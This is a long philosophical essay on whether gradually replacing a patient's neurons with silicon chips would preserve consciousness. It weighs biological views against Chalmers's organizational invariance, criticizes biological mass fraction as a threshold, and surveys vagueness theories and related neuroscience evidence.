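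Of the artificial parts tested inside a human brain, memory prostheses come closest to doing what neurons do. Robert Hampson and colleagues tested one in 2018 on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus. A mathematical model used the firing of one group of cells to predict how the next group should fire when the patient was forming a memory, and the electrodes then stimulated the second group in that pattern. Patients did about 35 per cent better on memory tests with the stimulation than without it. In a 2024 study, Brent Roeder and colleagues used fixed patterns meant to help patients remember particular kinds of image, such as animals or buildings. The stimulation clearly changed performance in about 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by nearly two to one. These prostheses help living cells do their job,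 and could not have taken over if the cells had been missing.

Nobody has managed this for a whole animal either, even in a computer. Researchers have long had a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, but according to Davy Deng, another doctoral student interviewed by the McGovern Institute, they still haven't emulated its brain activity. He concludes that the diagram doesn't contain enough information, and he wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings from the whole animal as it behaves. The neuroscientist Ila Fiete is more hopeful, because some recent studies have combined wiring diagrams with machine learning to infer what individual neurons do.

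We can learn a lot about current technology from these results, but much less about what the laws of nature allow. Someone who thinks a perfect artificial neuron is impossible needs to explain why further progress won't produce one.

### Is a perfect copy impossible, or just unconscious?

Some philosophers and scientists think a silicon system that functions exactly like a brain could never exist, and others think it could exist but might have no experience. These views are easy to confuse because people on both sides say that biology matters. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, separates them by comparing Block, who thinks biology contributes something nonfunctional to consciousness, with Cao, who thinks biology matters only because nothing else can perform the necessary functions.

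Cao says her argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance. Two systems with the same organization might always have the same experiences, even if only brains can have the organization of a brain.

Godfrey-Smith also denies that isomorphs are possible, at least in ordinary computer materials. He bases this on what he calls the metabolic side of life, the processes by which cells maintain themselves against decay. These processes happen at the scale of nanometres, in water, where water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times per second. Cells work by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Engineers, by contrast, design computers so that running them changes the hardware as little as possible. Godfrey-Smith accepts that a computer could really perceive, learn and remember, but thinks it would share only the coarse features of these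 abilities with us. He therefore sees no reason to expect it to have experiences much like ours.

He calls this a kind of functionalism, since what matters is what cells do, not what they contain. He must then explain why these particular fine-grained functions matter to experience. He can point to plasticity and the brain's rhythms, but a critic could say that these might not require metabolism. Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that the account fails, largely because of the nature of metabolism and how it divides into modules.

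Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru reach a similar position with a theory they call biological computationalism. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes their view that brains compute in a hybrid way, with continuous processes and discrete events such as spikes affecting one another. They also think that processes at different scales, from molecules to the whole brain, are inseparable and constrained by metabolism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) adds that, on their account, changing the activity at one scale alters the entire computation. If so, a neuron has no self-contained local function that a chip could take over.

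Milinkovic and Aru allow that a material other than carbon could support consciousness if it computed in the same style as the brain. They reject conventional digital chips as isomorphs, but they don't claim that a true isomorph would lack experience. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* objects that they haven't fully explained why experience should require these features. The features may just be how brains happen to produce it.

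Chalmers gives everyone who thinks that silicon can't do a neuron's job the same answer he gave to Searle's story of paralysis. His principle is only about isomorphs, so it would hold even if they were right about silicon. He says the same about the possibility that a chip with enough computing power wouldn't fit into the available space. He argues that gradual replacement must be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary to say the principle held only for those.

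This protects the principle but makes it less useful. If only living cells can match a neuron closely enough, the principle implies that similar living brains have similar experiences, which most biological theorists already believe. It implies nothing about devices that someone could build. The argument about Joe could still apply to a rough copy, but only if the copy left his judgements intact, and Godfrey-Smith disputes whether any device could do that.

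People who think the operation would remove consciousness without any outward sign also have to assume that chips can do everything neurons do. If they can't, the patient will become forgetful, confused or paralysed, and doctors will be able to see roughly when. Asking what happens to the patient's consciousness would then be much like asking what happens to consciousness in dementia, and the answer would depend on which abilities the chips had failed to preserve.

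Godfrey-Smith leaves open the possibility of replacing neurons with living artificial cells. He doesn't think that particular molecules must matter, so engineers might one day build such cells with a different chemistry and their own metabolism. If these cells could do everything neurons do, he would have no objection to Chalmers's argument about them.

### Perfect chips without experience

Block grants for the sake of argument that perfect chips are possible. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), he distinguishes a role from its realizer, the physical mechanism that performs it. A vase and a biscuit are both fragile because they break when struck, but they break for different physical reasons. Block thinks experience may depend on the mechanism and not just on the role. His main suggestion is that it depends on how brains keep converting electrical signals into chemical ones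 and back.

The physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed Block in 2026, says Block is open to the idea that different chemical reactions with the same sort of physiology could also support consciousness. So Block rules out much less than the slogan about meat suggests. But Godfrey-Smith notes that chemical synapses are obviously useful because they make it easier for a brain to rewire itself through experience. If that is why they matter, a chip that rewired itself equally well would lack nothing important, and Block would have to agree with Cao that biology matters because of what it does. Otherwise, Block still has to explain why chemical synapses matter.

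The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defends the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Carroll says that Seth goes further than Block, because Seth emphasizes what physically does the computing as well as how it is done. Seth also rejects the equivalence premise. His *The Mythology of Conscious AI* (2026) cites research suggesting that neurons fire some of their spikes to clear metabolic waste. A silicon part that fired at the same moments for the same reason would need a silicon metabolism. A defender of Chalmers could reply that the part only needs to fire at those moments, whatever the reason. But it would then have to predict when waste would have built up, which would mean simulating the metabolism it lacks.

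*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) discusses an argument by Slawomir Nasuto and Mark Bishop about machines that contain real neurons. They hold that living tissue doesn't give a machine's states any meaning of their own unless the tissue keeps the self-maintaining organization it has in an animal. On this view, a chip that matched a neuron's mechanism wouldn't give those states meaning either, because it would still lack a metabolism.

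In *Position*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) answer the replacement argument directly. They start from idealism, the view that experience is the basic reality and that physical things are how it appears from outside. In their version, a conscious subject must appear as a living body that actively maintains itself. They grant that a chip could copy a neuron's function perfectly, but say it would be a "non-conscious logical tool". In their view, each replacement would cut off part of the subject's consciousness. The patient's thoughts might feel increasingly mechanical or foreign until experience stopped, leaving only "a speaking automaton".

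Bekkers and Ciaunica present their opponent as arguing that replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so replacing all of them makes none. A good answer to that argument is that each replacement removes a little, but Chalmers's argument depends on Joe's mistake, not on a series of small steps. Bekkers and Ciaunica's patient isn't mistaken, because the patient's thoughts really do feel strange. But the patient can't tell anyone, since their behaviour stays perfect. Searle's patient is in the same position, so Chalmers's reply to Searle applies here too.

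They also support their answer by citing Seth, as well as Milinkovic and Aru, for the claim that a neuron's function can't be separated from its metabolism. If that is true, the chip can't copy the neuron's function perfectly, and they were wrong to grant that it could.

Bekkers and Ciaunica's view of what makes something a subject faces a further difficulty. It requires a self-maintaining body with a history of physical vulnerability. The patient has that history, and in Chalmers's version only the brain has stopped metabolizing. They say the brain's own metabolism keeps a subject's consciousness separate from everything else, but their general argument about living bodies doesn't explain why the rest of the body couldn't do this.

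Bekkers and Ciaunica cite people with artificial limbs as evidence. Between 90 and 98 per cent of amputees feel a vivid phantom limb, sometimes for decades. In one study of successful prosthesis users, all found the device unnatural at first, and one compared it to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". Surgeons can make artificial limbs work better, and produce more natural brain activity, by connecting the remaining nerves to new areas of muscle and skin. Bekkers and Ciaunica see these cases as a mild version of what would happen to the replacement patient. They suggest that an artificial part feels like one's own to the extent that living tissue connects it to the body.

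But these limbs are far from functional copies. Most send back no sense of touch, temperature or position, so anyone who thinks that function is what matters would also expect them to feel foreign. The surgery helps by restoring some of the missing signals. Amputees can also say that the limb feels strange, which the replacement patient could not do. Bekkers and Ciaunica themselves mention an experiment in which amputees came to feel that a rubber hand belonged to them. The hand contained no living tissue, and the effect depended on the amputees seeing it touched just as they felt a touch.

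## Does the biological share of a brain's mass measure anything relevant?

Suppose that living tissue does matter, and that a patient who loses enough of it loses their soul. Someone might then say that the soul goes when less than half of the brain's mass is biological. The usual reply is that this is arbitrary, but people who say so may have any of four complaints in mind:

- **The rule measures the wrong thing.** A school that admitted pupils by shoe size would have this problem whichever size it chose.
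- **No evidence could favour one value over another.** There was presumably an exact number of people in Rome when Caesar died, but nobody can find it out now.
- **No fact makes one value special.** In that case there is nothing to find out, even for someone who knows everything about the brain.
- **Somebody merely chose the value.** Austrians can vote at 16 and most other Europeans at 18, and nobody thinks that Austrians grow up two years faster.

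One of these complaints can apply to a rule even if the others don't. Temperature is the right thing to measure if you want to know whether soup is hot, although no exact temperature separates hot soup from warm soup. Evidence is clearly lacking here, because a patient with perfect chips behaves the same at 60 per cent as at 40. Whether any value could be special depends partly on how vague words work. But if mass is the wrong thing to measure, no percentage of it can be the right threshold.

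### What the fraction depends on

The biological mass fraction is the mass of the living tissue in a brain divided by the brain's total mass, including any artificial parts. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* puts the average brain at 1,400 grams and about 1,350 cubic centimetres, which gives a density of about 1.04 grams per cubic centimetre. The density of solid silicon is about 2.33. If a surgeon replaces a share *v* of the brain's volume with silicon, the biological share of its mass is:

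(1 − *v*) × 1.04 / [(1 − *v*) × 1.04 + *v* × 2.33]

When *v* is one half, the biological share of the brain's mass is 31 per cent, because the patient has about 700 grams of living tissue and 1,570 grams of silicon taking up equal space. The share would have fallen to 50 per cent when silicon filled 31 per cent of the volume.

Real chips wouldn't be solid blocks of silicon, so the biological share would also depend on how engineers build them, which makes it an even worse measure. A 500-gram metal casing would lower this patient's share from 31 per cent to 25 without changing any neurons. If engineers could do the same work with 100 grams of circuitry, the share would be 88 per cent.

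The biological share also depends on what counts as part of the brain. The skull contains roughly 200 cubic centimetres of blood and up to 150 of cerebrospinal fluid, the clear liquid around the brain. Counting both as biological would raise the first patient's biological share from 31 per cent to about 40. In Moravec's version of the operation, the computer that takes over from the brain stands beside the operating table. If the computer counts as part of the brain and weighs 50 kilograms, the share falls below 3 per cent as soon as the surgeon connects it, before any tissue is removed. If it doesn't count, the share stays at 100 per cent until all the tissue is gone.

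The switch in the dancing qualia argument shows that the biological share of a brain's mass and the parts doing the work can each change without the other. Chalmers says that an idle silicon backup circuit is so irrelevant to his brain's processing that he might as well have eaten it, but it adds to the mass in his skull and so lowers the biological share. When someone flips the switch, silicon takes over that region's work, but the share stays the same because both circuits are still there. If a surgeon later destroys the idle neurons, the share falls again, although every part that was working still works. Someone who thinks that living tissue matters presumably cares about the tissue that is working.

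### Equal masses do unequal work

A defender of the rule could count neurons instead and say that the soul goes when chips have replaced half of them. That would at least make the weight of the chips irrelevant. But counting neurons gives very different answers from measuring mass, as the figures in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) show. The figures come from a count by Frederico Azevedo and colleagues, who found an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of adult men, somewhat fewer than the hundred billion that Chalmers assumed.

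| Part of the brain | Mass | Share of mass | Neurons | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with the fibres beneath it | 1,233 g | 82% | 16 billion | 19% |
| Cerebellum | 154 g | 10% | 69 billion | 80% |
| Everything else | about 120 g | 8% | about 1 billion | about 1% |

Whether a brain is mostly biological can depend on whether we measure by mass or by number of neurons. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, contains about 35 times as many neurons per gram as the cortex. If a surgeon replaced only the cerebellum, with parts of the same weight, 90 per cent of the brain's mass would still be biological, but only 20 per cent of its neurons. If the surgeon instead replaced only the cortex in the same way, 18 per cent of the mass and 81 per cent of the neurons would still be biological.

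These counts are uncertain. Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the famous figure of 86 billion neurons comes from four brains, which is only enough to put the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same method, suggests an average between 61 and 73 billion. One of these brains weighed 1,014 grams and had 72 billion neurons, while another weighed 1,386 grams and had 62 billion. Five brains are too few to establish much, but they don't support using mass to estimate the number of neurons.

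The total number of neurons isn't obviously a better measure of what matters. According to *The elephant brain in numbers*, an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. Few people would conclude that elephants are three times as conscious as we are. In the elephant, 97.5 per cent of the neurons are in the cerebellum, and the cortex has about a third as many neurons as ours, though it weighs more than twice as much.

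Doctors have learned much of what they know about which parts of the brain matter to consciousness from people who are missing some of them. People born without a cerebellum lack the structure that normally contains four fifths of the brain's neurons, yet nobody doubts that they are conscious. The condition is rare, and doctors usually find small remnants of the structure. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* describes outcomes ranging from early death to movement problems of varying severity. In 2015, Feng Yu and colleagues reported on a 24-year-old woman in China who had no cerebellum and had not walked unaided until she was seven. *Small but Mighty* rejects the popular idea that such people can be unaffected, since every well-studied case involved both motor and cognitive problems, such as slurred speech and late language.

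People can also be conscious with half a cortex. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (*Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults*, 2019) scanned six adults who had lost one hemisphere to epilepsy surgery between the ages of three months and eleven years. Such surgery weakens one side of the body and eliminates half the visual field. But the six scored between 91 and 118 for verbal comprehension, where the average is 100, and the connections within each of their main brain networks were about as strong as in other people.

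The researchers had chosen patients who were doing well, and many others do worse. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, report IQ scores from 47 to 102, with a median of 77, for 22 people who had a hemisphere disconnected. The disease that led to the surgery may partly explain the low scores. People can also cope after losing a hemisphere as adults. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a high-functioning middle-aged man who had lost nearly all of one hemisphere six years earlier, after a stroke.

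Damage to a much smaller part of the brain can put someone in a coma. *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions* (Fischer, 2016) compared 12 brainstem injuries that had caused comas with 24 that had not. The comas were associated with damage to one small region of the pons, in the upper part of the brainstem. Neuroscience News' *Insight Into the ‘Seat of Human Consciousness’* reports that ten of the 12 injuries involved this region, compared with one of the other 24. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* adds that widespread damage to both hemispheres can also cause a coma, but damage to one hemisphere generally doesn't. The region in the pons may keep the rest of the brain awake without producing experience itself.

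Two hypothetical patients have each lost a hemisphere of the brain. Surgeons leave the space in the first patient's skull empty and give the second patient a silicon hemisphere of the same volume. Both have about 700 grams of living brain tissue, but the biological share is 100 per cent for the first patient and 31 per cent for the second. If a person loses the soul when the biological share falls to half, only the second patient has lost it. Removing the silicon would then restore the soul, but it would also leave the patient half blind and weak on one side.

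Someone could answer that the silicon isn't just extra weight, because it now does half of the second patient's thinking. This is a better reason to think the patient has lost something, but it depends on how much of the thinking living tissue does, which mass doesn't measure.

None of the patients in these studies received a replacement for the tissue they lost, so the cases show which tissue a person can lose and still be awake, but not what would happen if a chip replaced it. If perfect chips replaced the region in the pons, the patient would go on talking, and people would disagree about whether the patient was conscious for the same reasons as before. The cerebellum cases also don't prove that a silicon cerebellum would leave experience unchanged.

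Surgeons can also change what tissue does while leaving it alive. They now usually prefer hemispherotomy, in which they disconnect a diseased hemisphere but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity in ten children before and after surgeons disconnected a hemisphere or a large part of one. After surgery, the isolated cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep while the children were awake. The team provisionally concludes that this cortex had little or no awareness.

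Bauer and colleagues found that isolated hemispheres still had coordinated activity in the default-mode network, a group of regions that become more active when people remember or daydream. They consider this activity necessary for consciousness but not enough to show that it is present. Colombo and colleagues point out that coordination within such networks can also persist in comas and under general anaesthesia, so the slow waves seem to be better evidence. Measuring the biological share of the brain's mass wouldn't help settle the question, since these brains are entirely biological before and after the operation.

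### Living tissue and original tissue

Some people who think silicon would remove the soul may really be worried about losing the patient's original brain, whatever replaces it. The biological mass fraction can't measure that loss, because it measures how much of the brain is alive, regardless of how long the matter has been there.

A living brain replaces much of its own matter, but it stays 100 per cent biological however much it replaces. Neurons break down and rebuild most of their proteins within days or weeks. But most neurons in the cortex are about as old as the person and keep most of their original DNA, and biologists have found proteins in rat neurons that survive for more than a year.

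Some scientists hope to replace whole pieces of cortex with living tissue. In 2023, a team led by Isaac Chen at the University of Pennsylvania reported transplanting lab-grown human brain tissue into the damaged visual cortex of adult rats. Within three months, some of the human neurons were responding to what the rats saw. The biologist Jean Hébert has proposed replacing ageing human cortex with young tissue a little at a time, slowly enough for the brain to transfer its functions to the new parts. Nobody has done this in a person. But if surgeons eventually did this to the whole brain, the patient's brain would be entirely biological and have none of its original neurons.

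This patient was never at risk under a rule based on biological mass. Someone who values the original tissue would say that almost everything important had gone. They would have to worry as much about Swinburne's patient, whose surgeons use tissue from clones, as about one whose surgeons use chips. Conversely, a brain preserved in formalin is mostly original matter, but none of it is alive. Knowing the biological share of a brain's mass doesn't help answer whether a person could survive a complete change of matter.

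It isn't always clear what should count as biological, either. One of the artificial neurons described earlier contains nonliving protein filaments from bacteria. Godfrey-Smith imagines artificial cells that would be alive but have a different chemistry from ours. Anyone defending a rule based on a percentage has to decide how much of each to count, and can't do that without knowing why living tissue was supposed to matter.

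### Giving more weight to important regions

A defender might say that mass was only a rough guide, and that some parts of the brain matter more than others. They could instead take the fraction of each part that is still living and average these fractions, weighting each part by its importance to consciousness. The soul would go when this average fell too low.

The patient's total depends on the weights. Suppose that chips have replaced only the cerebellum. The total is 0.9 if the weights follow mass and 0.2 if they follow neuron counts. If the cerebellum gets no weight, because people without one are conscious, the total is still 1.

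We can use the cases of brain damage to propose weights. Suppose the coma region in the brainstem gets 0.4, each hemisphere gets 0.3, and consciousness requires a total above 0.6. Losing one hemisphere leaves 0.7, which is enough. Losing both leaves 0.4, and losing the brainstem region leaves 0.6, so either loss would cause a coma. This roughly fits what doctors have observed, but so does a rule that gives the brainstem region 0.5 and each hemisphere 0.25, and requires a total above 0.5.

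The two rules disagree about a patient who has chips in place of one hemisphere and half of the other. The total is 0.55 under the first rule, which is too low, and 0.625 under the second, which is enough. Doctors could perhaps study people who had lost that much tissue, with no replacement, to learn which rule better predicts the effects of brain damage. But they couldn't learn which rule is right about chips, because a patient with perfect chips would stay awake and talk whichever rule is right.

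Even for brain damage, a fixed weight for each part may be too simple. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* compared 171 injuries to the cortex, 107 of which had caused a temporary or prolonged loss of consciousness. It found no single place in the cortex where damage was associated with losing consciousness, but how the damaged area's activity normally relates to activity in the brainstem did predict it. So the importance of a piece of cortex seems to depend on the network it belongs to. Parts also can't be judged one at a time because very small injuries can cause a coma if they affect both sides of the system that keeps the brain awake (*Coma and cerebral imaging*).

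Applying such weights to chips raises a bigger problem. The brainstem region matters more than its size suggests because of what it does for the rest of the brain. A perfect chip does the same thing, so it should get the same weight as the tissue it replaced. Anyone who wants to give the chip less weight has to name something else that living tissue contributes, such as metabolism, and explain why consciousness or the soul needs it. That explanation would be the reason to think the patient had lost something, and the percentage would be at best a rough estimate of how much metabolism was left.

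### Lines chosen for practical reasons

A dividing line can be a good one even if somebody merely chose it. In 1984, a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that time, a streak of cells appears that marks where the body will form, and soon the embryo can no longer split into twins. But the committee accepted that development is continuous, with no single biological stage after which keeping an embryo alive becomes wrong. It still thought the law needed a precise limit, partly to reassure the public. Parliament adopted the limit in 1990.

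The 14-day rule for embryo research works because scientists can count days, everyone knows the limit in advance, and it applies equally to every laboratory. A limit of 13 days would have worked just as well. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its guidelines' outright ban on research beyond 14 days and said that regulators could consider it case by case. This change didn't require any discovery about when an embryo gains a soul, because the limit had never depended on that.

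The legal rules about brain death depend much more on facts about the patient, specifically how the brain functions. Under a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, a person is dead if all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem, have irreversibly stopped. British doctors concentrate on the brainstem. They first establish that the patient is in a coma with a known and irreversible cause. Then they check whether the pupils react to light, whether the patient coughs or gags, and whether the patient tries to breathe off the ventilator. Doctors don't measure the mass of living tissue under either standard, and a patient could show none of these responses while much of the cortex was still alive.

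The replacement patient would pass all these tests, even with no living neurons left. This doesn't settle whether the patient is conscious or has a soul, because the people who wrote the rules weren't thinking of silicon brains. But when doctors needed to decide when to stop treatment and when they could remove organs, they chose tests of what the brain can still do.

Lawmakers might one day need a threshold for brain replacement too, such as a halfway point at which surgeons must stop and ask the patient for consent again. One country could set the threshold at 40 per cent and another at 60 without either being wrong, and a patient who crossed the border between them would not gain or lose a soul. Even for this purpose, mass would be a poor measure, because a manufacturer could move a patient across the threshold by selling them a lighter casing.

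## Must there be an exact point at which consciousness is lost?

A government can choose the point at which surgeons must stop and ask for consent, but that choice doesn't determine when a patient stops being conscious. Even if nobody can say when that happens, it doesn't follow that it never happens. The same reasoning would show that there is no difference between a heap of sand and a single grain, since nobody can say exactly when a heap stops being a heap as grains are removed.

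### Heaps and brains

A million grains of sand can make a heap. Taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so 999,999 grains are a heap too, and so are 999,998. If we keep going, we have to say that one grain is a heap. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. Here is the same argument about the replacement patient:

1. The patient is conscious before the operation.
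2. If a patient is conscious, replacing one more neuron with a chip leaves them conscious.
3. So the patient is still conscious when no neurons are left.

The argument works just as well backwards. One grain isn't a heap, and adding a grain never makes a heap, so a million grains aren't a heap. Someone who is sure that the silicon brain isn't conscious could put the neurons back one at a time and conclude that ordinary people aren't conscious either. An argument that leads to both conclusions can't be a good reason to believe either.

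The lack of an exact threshold doesn't show that the two ends of the series are alike. Someone who thinks the replacement removes consciousness may say that it is lost somewhere in the middle, at no exact point. But they still need a reason to think it is lost at all, because people disagree about whether the silicon brain is conscious, whereas we can see that one grain isn't a heap.

Chalmers denies that his argument is a sorites. He says sorites arguments gain their force by ignoring a continuum between two apparent opposites, whereas he accepts that there could be one. His objection is that Joe would be mistaken about his own experience. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers doesn't rely on premise 2. If experience could fade gradually to nothing, replacing one neuron might be enough to end a very faint experience.

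But Chalmers considers only one sort of continuum. In his middle cases, experience may be very faint but is definitely present. A shrinking heap, by contrast, passes through a stage at which it is neither clearly a heap nor clearly not one. For consciousness to be lost in this way, a patient would have to be neither clearly conscious nor clearly not at some stage. Chalmers, like many philosophers, doubts that this is possible.

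### Three theories of blurred boundaries

Philosophers disagree about how to describe borderline cases in general. To compare their theories, imagine an operation with 100 steps, each replacing one per cent of the neurons. Brain 0 is all neurons and brain 100 is all silicon. Suppose that brains 0 to 40 are clearly conscious, brains 60 to 100 clearly aren't, and the ones in between are borderline.

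According to epistemicism, there is an exact last conscious brain, just as there is an exact minimum size for a heap, but we can't know which brain it is. On this view, premise 2 is false. If the last conscious brain is brain 47, for example, then brain 48 is not conscious. Timothy Williamson, the theory's best-known defender, thinks that our use of a word fixes its boundary in a way too complicated for us to trace. Swinburne's view that replacing one unidentifiable neuron could end a person's existence is similar, although he is talking about people, not words.

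Supervaluationists think there are many acceptable ways to draw the line and that nothing makes any one of them the correct one. In this example, the last conscious brain could be any from 40 to 59, which gives 20 acceptable lines. A statement is true if it is true on all 20 lines, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. "Brain 50 is conscious" is true on ten lines and false on the other ten, so it is neither true nor false.

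Every line puts the end of consciousness at some step, so the statement "some step ends consciousness" is true on all 20 lines and therefore true. But "the step from brain 50 to brain 51 ends consciousness" is true on only one line, and so is the same statement about any other step from brain 40 to brain 60. So some step ends consciousness, but we can't truly say of any particular step that it does. Similarly, someone who promises a friend a kitten from a litter of six owes them a kitten, but not any particular one.

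Other philosophers think that truth comes in degrees. If we measure the degree by the share of lines on which a statement is true, "brain 45 is conscious" is 0.75 true, "brain 50 is conscious" is 0.5 true, and "brain 55 is conscious" is 0.25 true. Each step through the borderline region lowers the degree by only 0.05, so "If brain 50 is conscious, so is brain 51" is very nearly true, which explains why premise 2 is so tempting. But over the 20 steps of the borderline region, the claim that the brain is conscious goes from completely true to completely false.

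Simon points out in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017) that these theories also disagree about logic. Epistemicists and supervaluationists both accept that brain 50 is either conscious or not. On many theories with degrees of truth, that claim is only half true.

The example is too neat because it has an exact first borderline brain, number 41. Most philosophers who reject epistemicism would say it is also unclear which lines are acceptable, so the borderline region has blurred edges too. Critics think this doesn't solve the problem, because it arises again at those edges.

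### A bronze statue that turns to gold

Mogensen thinks someone with a biological theory of consciousness can use borderline cases to answer Chalmers. Suppose experience is a kind of brain activity, in the way that water is H2O. Then activity in silicon wouldn't be experience, however closely it matched a brain's, just as a clear, drinkable liquid made of other molecules wouldn't be water. Suppose also that a person's whole experience at any moment is a single pattern of activity connecting many parts of the brain.

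Each chip does what its neuron did, so replacing neurons preserves this pattern and changes only what it is made of. As more neurons are replaced, it becomes less clear that this is still *brain* activity, and nobody can say exactly how much of the active matter has to be neural. Halfway through, it is therefore indeterminate whether the patient is having the original experience of bright uniforms and a roaring crowd. But the patient definitely isn't having a different experience, such as one of pale pink uniforms, because that would require a different pattern.

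Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace tiny parts of it with gold, always keeping its shape. At some stage it is indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, though it definitely doesn't hold a bronze of anyone else.

If Mogensen is right, it is unclear whether Joe has any experience, but if he does, it is exactly as vivid as he says. Joe is therefore not a conscious person who is wrong about his experience. Vivid experience also doesn't vanish at a particular step, in the sense that we can't truly say of any two neighbouring brains that one has it and the other doesn't.

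Joe will still insist that he is definitely conscious. This doesn't trouble Mogensen, since anyone with a biological theory of consciousness already accepts that Robot would insist on this too. Chalmers's claim that people are good judges of their own experience is a generalization from people who are clearly conscious, and there are no agreed borderline cases to test it on.

The hardest part to accept is that there might be no fact about whether Joe's headache hurts. Once we know how much of the statue is bronze and how much is gold, there is nothing more to discover about whether it is "a bronze". But even if we knew everything about Joe's neurons and chips, we would still want to know whether he was in pain before deciding whether to give him morphine. Someone who believes that pain just is a kind of brain activity has to say there may be nothing more to know. Mogensen gives them a consistent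 answer to Chalmers, but he doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe that pain is brain activity.

### Replacing the visual areas first

Chalmers could respond with the case in which the surgeon replaces the visual areas first. If experience is brain activity, we might expect this patient to be definitely conscious but blind without knowing it. This brings back the kind of mistake Chalmers finds incredible.

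To avoid this, Mogensen assumes what he calls neural holism. Under this assumption, the neurons that handle sound, for example, produce experience only as part of an overall pattern that combines information from across the brain. The patient has the whole of the original experience, including the red uniforms, if the overall pattern still counts as brain activity, and none of it otherwise. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether the patient sees, hears or feels anything.

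That may seem to imply that people blinded by damage to the visual areas can't hear either. Mogensen answers that their brains still have an overall pattern of activity, but it contains no visual information. The replacement patient's pattern does, because the chips supply it.

The case for neural holism starts from the unity of experience. In *Counting Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) use Proust's example of a man who tastes a madeleine and remembers his childhood in Combray. There is something it is like for him to have the taste and the memories together. One explanation is that they are parts of a single larger experience. Mogensen adds that each part is conscious only because it belongs to that whole. If the whole experience is an overall pattern of brain activity, neural holism follows. Chalmers can't easily object, because he and the philosopher Tim Bayne defended a view of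 this kind in 2003, although he has some reservations about it.

Neural holism has a strange consequence, though. If the patient's overall pattern of activity still counts as brain activity after the surgeon replaces the visual areas, the patient sees red with visual areas made entirely of silicon. Many people drawn to biological theories would want to deny this.

Suppose that replacing the visual areas is just enough to make it indeterminate whether the patient's overall pattern is brain activity. It is then indeterminate whether their headache hurts, even though every neuron involved in the headache is alive and working normally. If the surgeon disconnects the visual chips, the patient becomes blind, but everything still working in the brain is living tissue, so the headache definitely hurts. It is hard to believe that disconnecting a part used for seeing could settle whether a headache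 hurts.

Someone could reject holism because they agree with Lamme that the visual areas can produce experience by themselves. But Lamme's theory also casts doubt on Chalmers's claim about self-knowledge. Mogensen therefore thinks that Chalmers faces a problem whether he accepts holism or rejects it on Lamme's grounds. He admits that Chalmers might avoid the problem by using the philosopher Lee's argument against holism, which doesn't rely on a theory like Lamme's, but he thinks his own version of holism is weak enough to survive Lee's objections.

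### Fainter handwriting

Epistemicists can't use the reply about the bronze statue, because they think there is an exact point at which the patient's brain stops being a brain. They have to say that replacing one neuron ends a vivid experience. Supervaluationists may also be uneasy, since they accept that some replacement ends the experience. Mogensen offers both groups an analogy to make a sudden loss less surprising.

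If you write out a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing less hard with the pencil each time, the writing gets fainter until it can't be read. But even the last readable copy still describes the socks as bright yellow.

Experiences also represent things, such as the colour of a uniform. Mogensen suggests that replacing neurons might weaken whatever carries the experience in the brain without changing what it represents. The uniforms would look bright red to Joe until one more replacement left nothing to carry the experience. He wouldn't notice the weakening, because we usually find out about our experiences by attending to what they represent, as when we try to examine our experience of a blue sky and end up looking at the sky.

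The analogy makes it easier to understand how a small change could end a vivid experience, but it seems to work better for colours than for pain. We can easily think of the red as belonging to the uniform, whereas the severity of a headache seems to belong to the experience itself. It is also unclear what would make a carrier of experience "faint" when it functions in the brain as well as ever.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) explains how Joe could have less experience of the same quality. He first argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. Otherwise, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and there would be nothing wrong with doing it.

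He then supposes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines building one from unreliable parts. Each part responds correctly to its inputs 99 per cent of the time, but on one lucky run they all respond correctly every time. He imagines gradually making the parts less reliable until their responses are completely random. If every response were still correct, that would be a coincidence, and the computer wouldn't be running the program at all.

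Bostrom finds it implausible that a computer's experience would disappear at an exact level of reliability in its parts. The experience can't disappear piece by piece either, with sounds going before colours, because all the parts are equally unreliable. He concludes that the amount of the whole experience must decrease while its quality stays the same. For example, a computer might have 0.85 of a stream of experience.

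In the replacement series, the chips are perfectly reliable. If a computer running the right program is conscious, as Bostrom assumes, the silicon brain should have as much experience as the living one. So his examples give no reason to think the amount of experience would fall as chips replaced neurons. He claims only that it could, which is enough to challenge Chalmers's list of options. He accepts that there may be other good arguments for organizational invariance.

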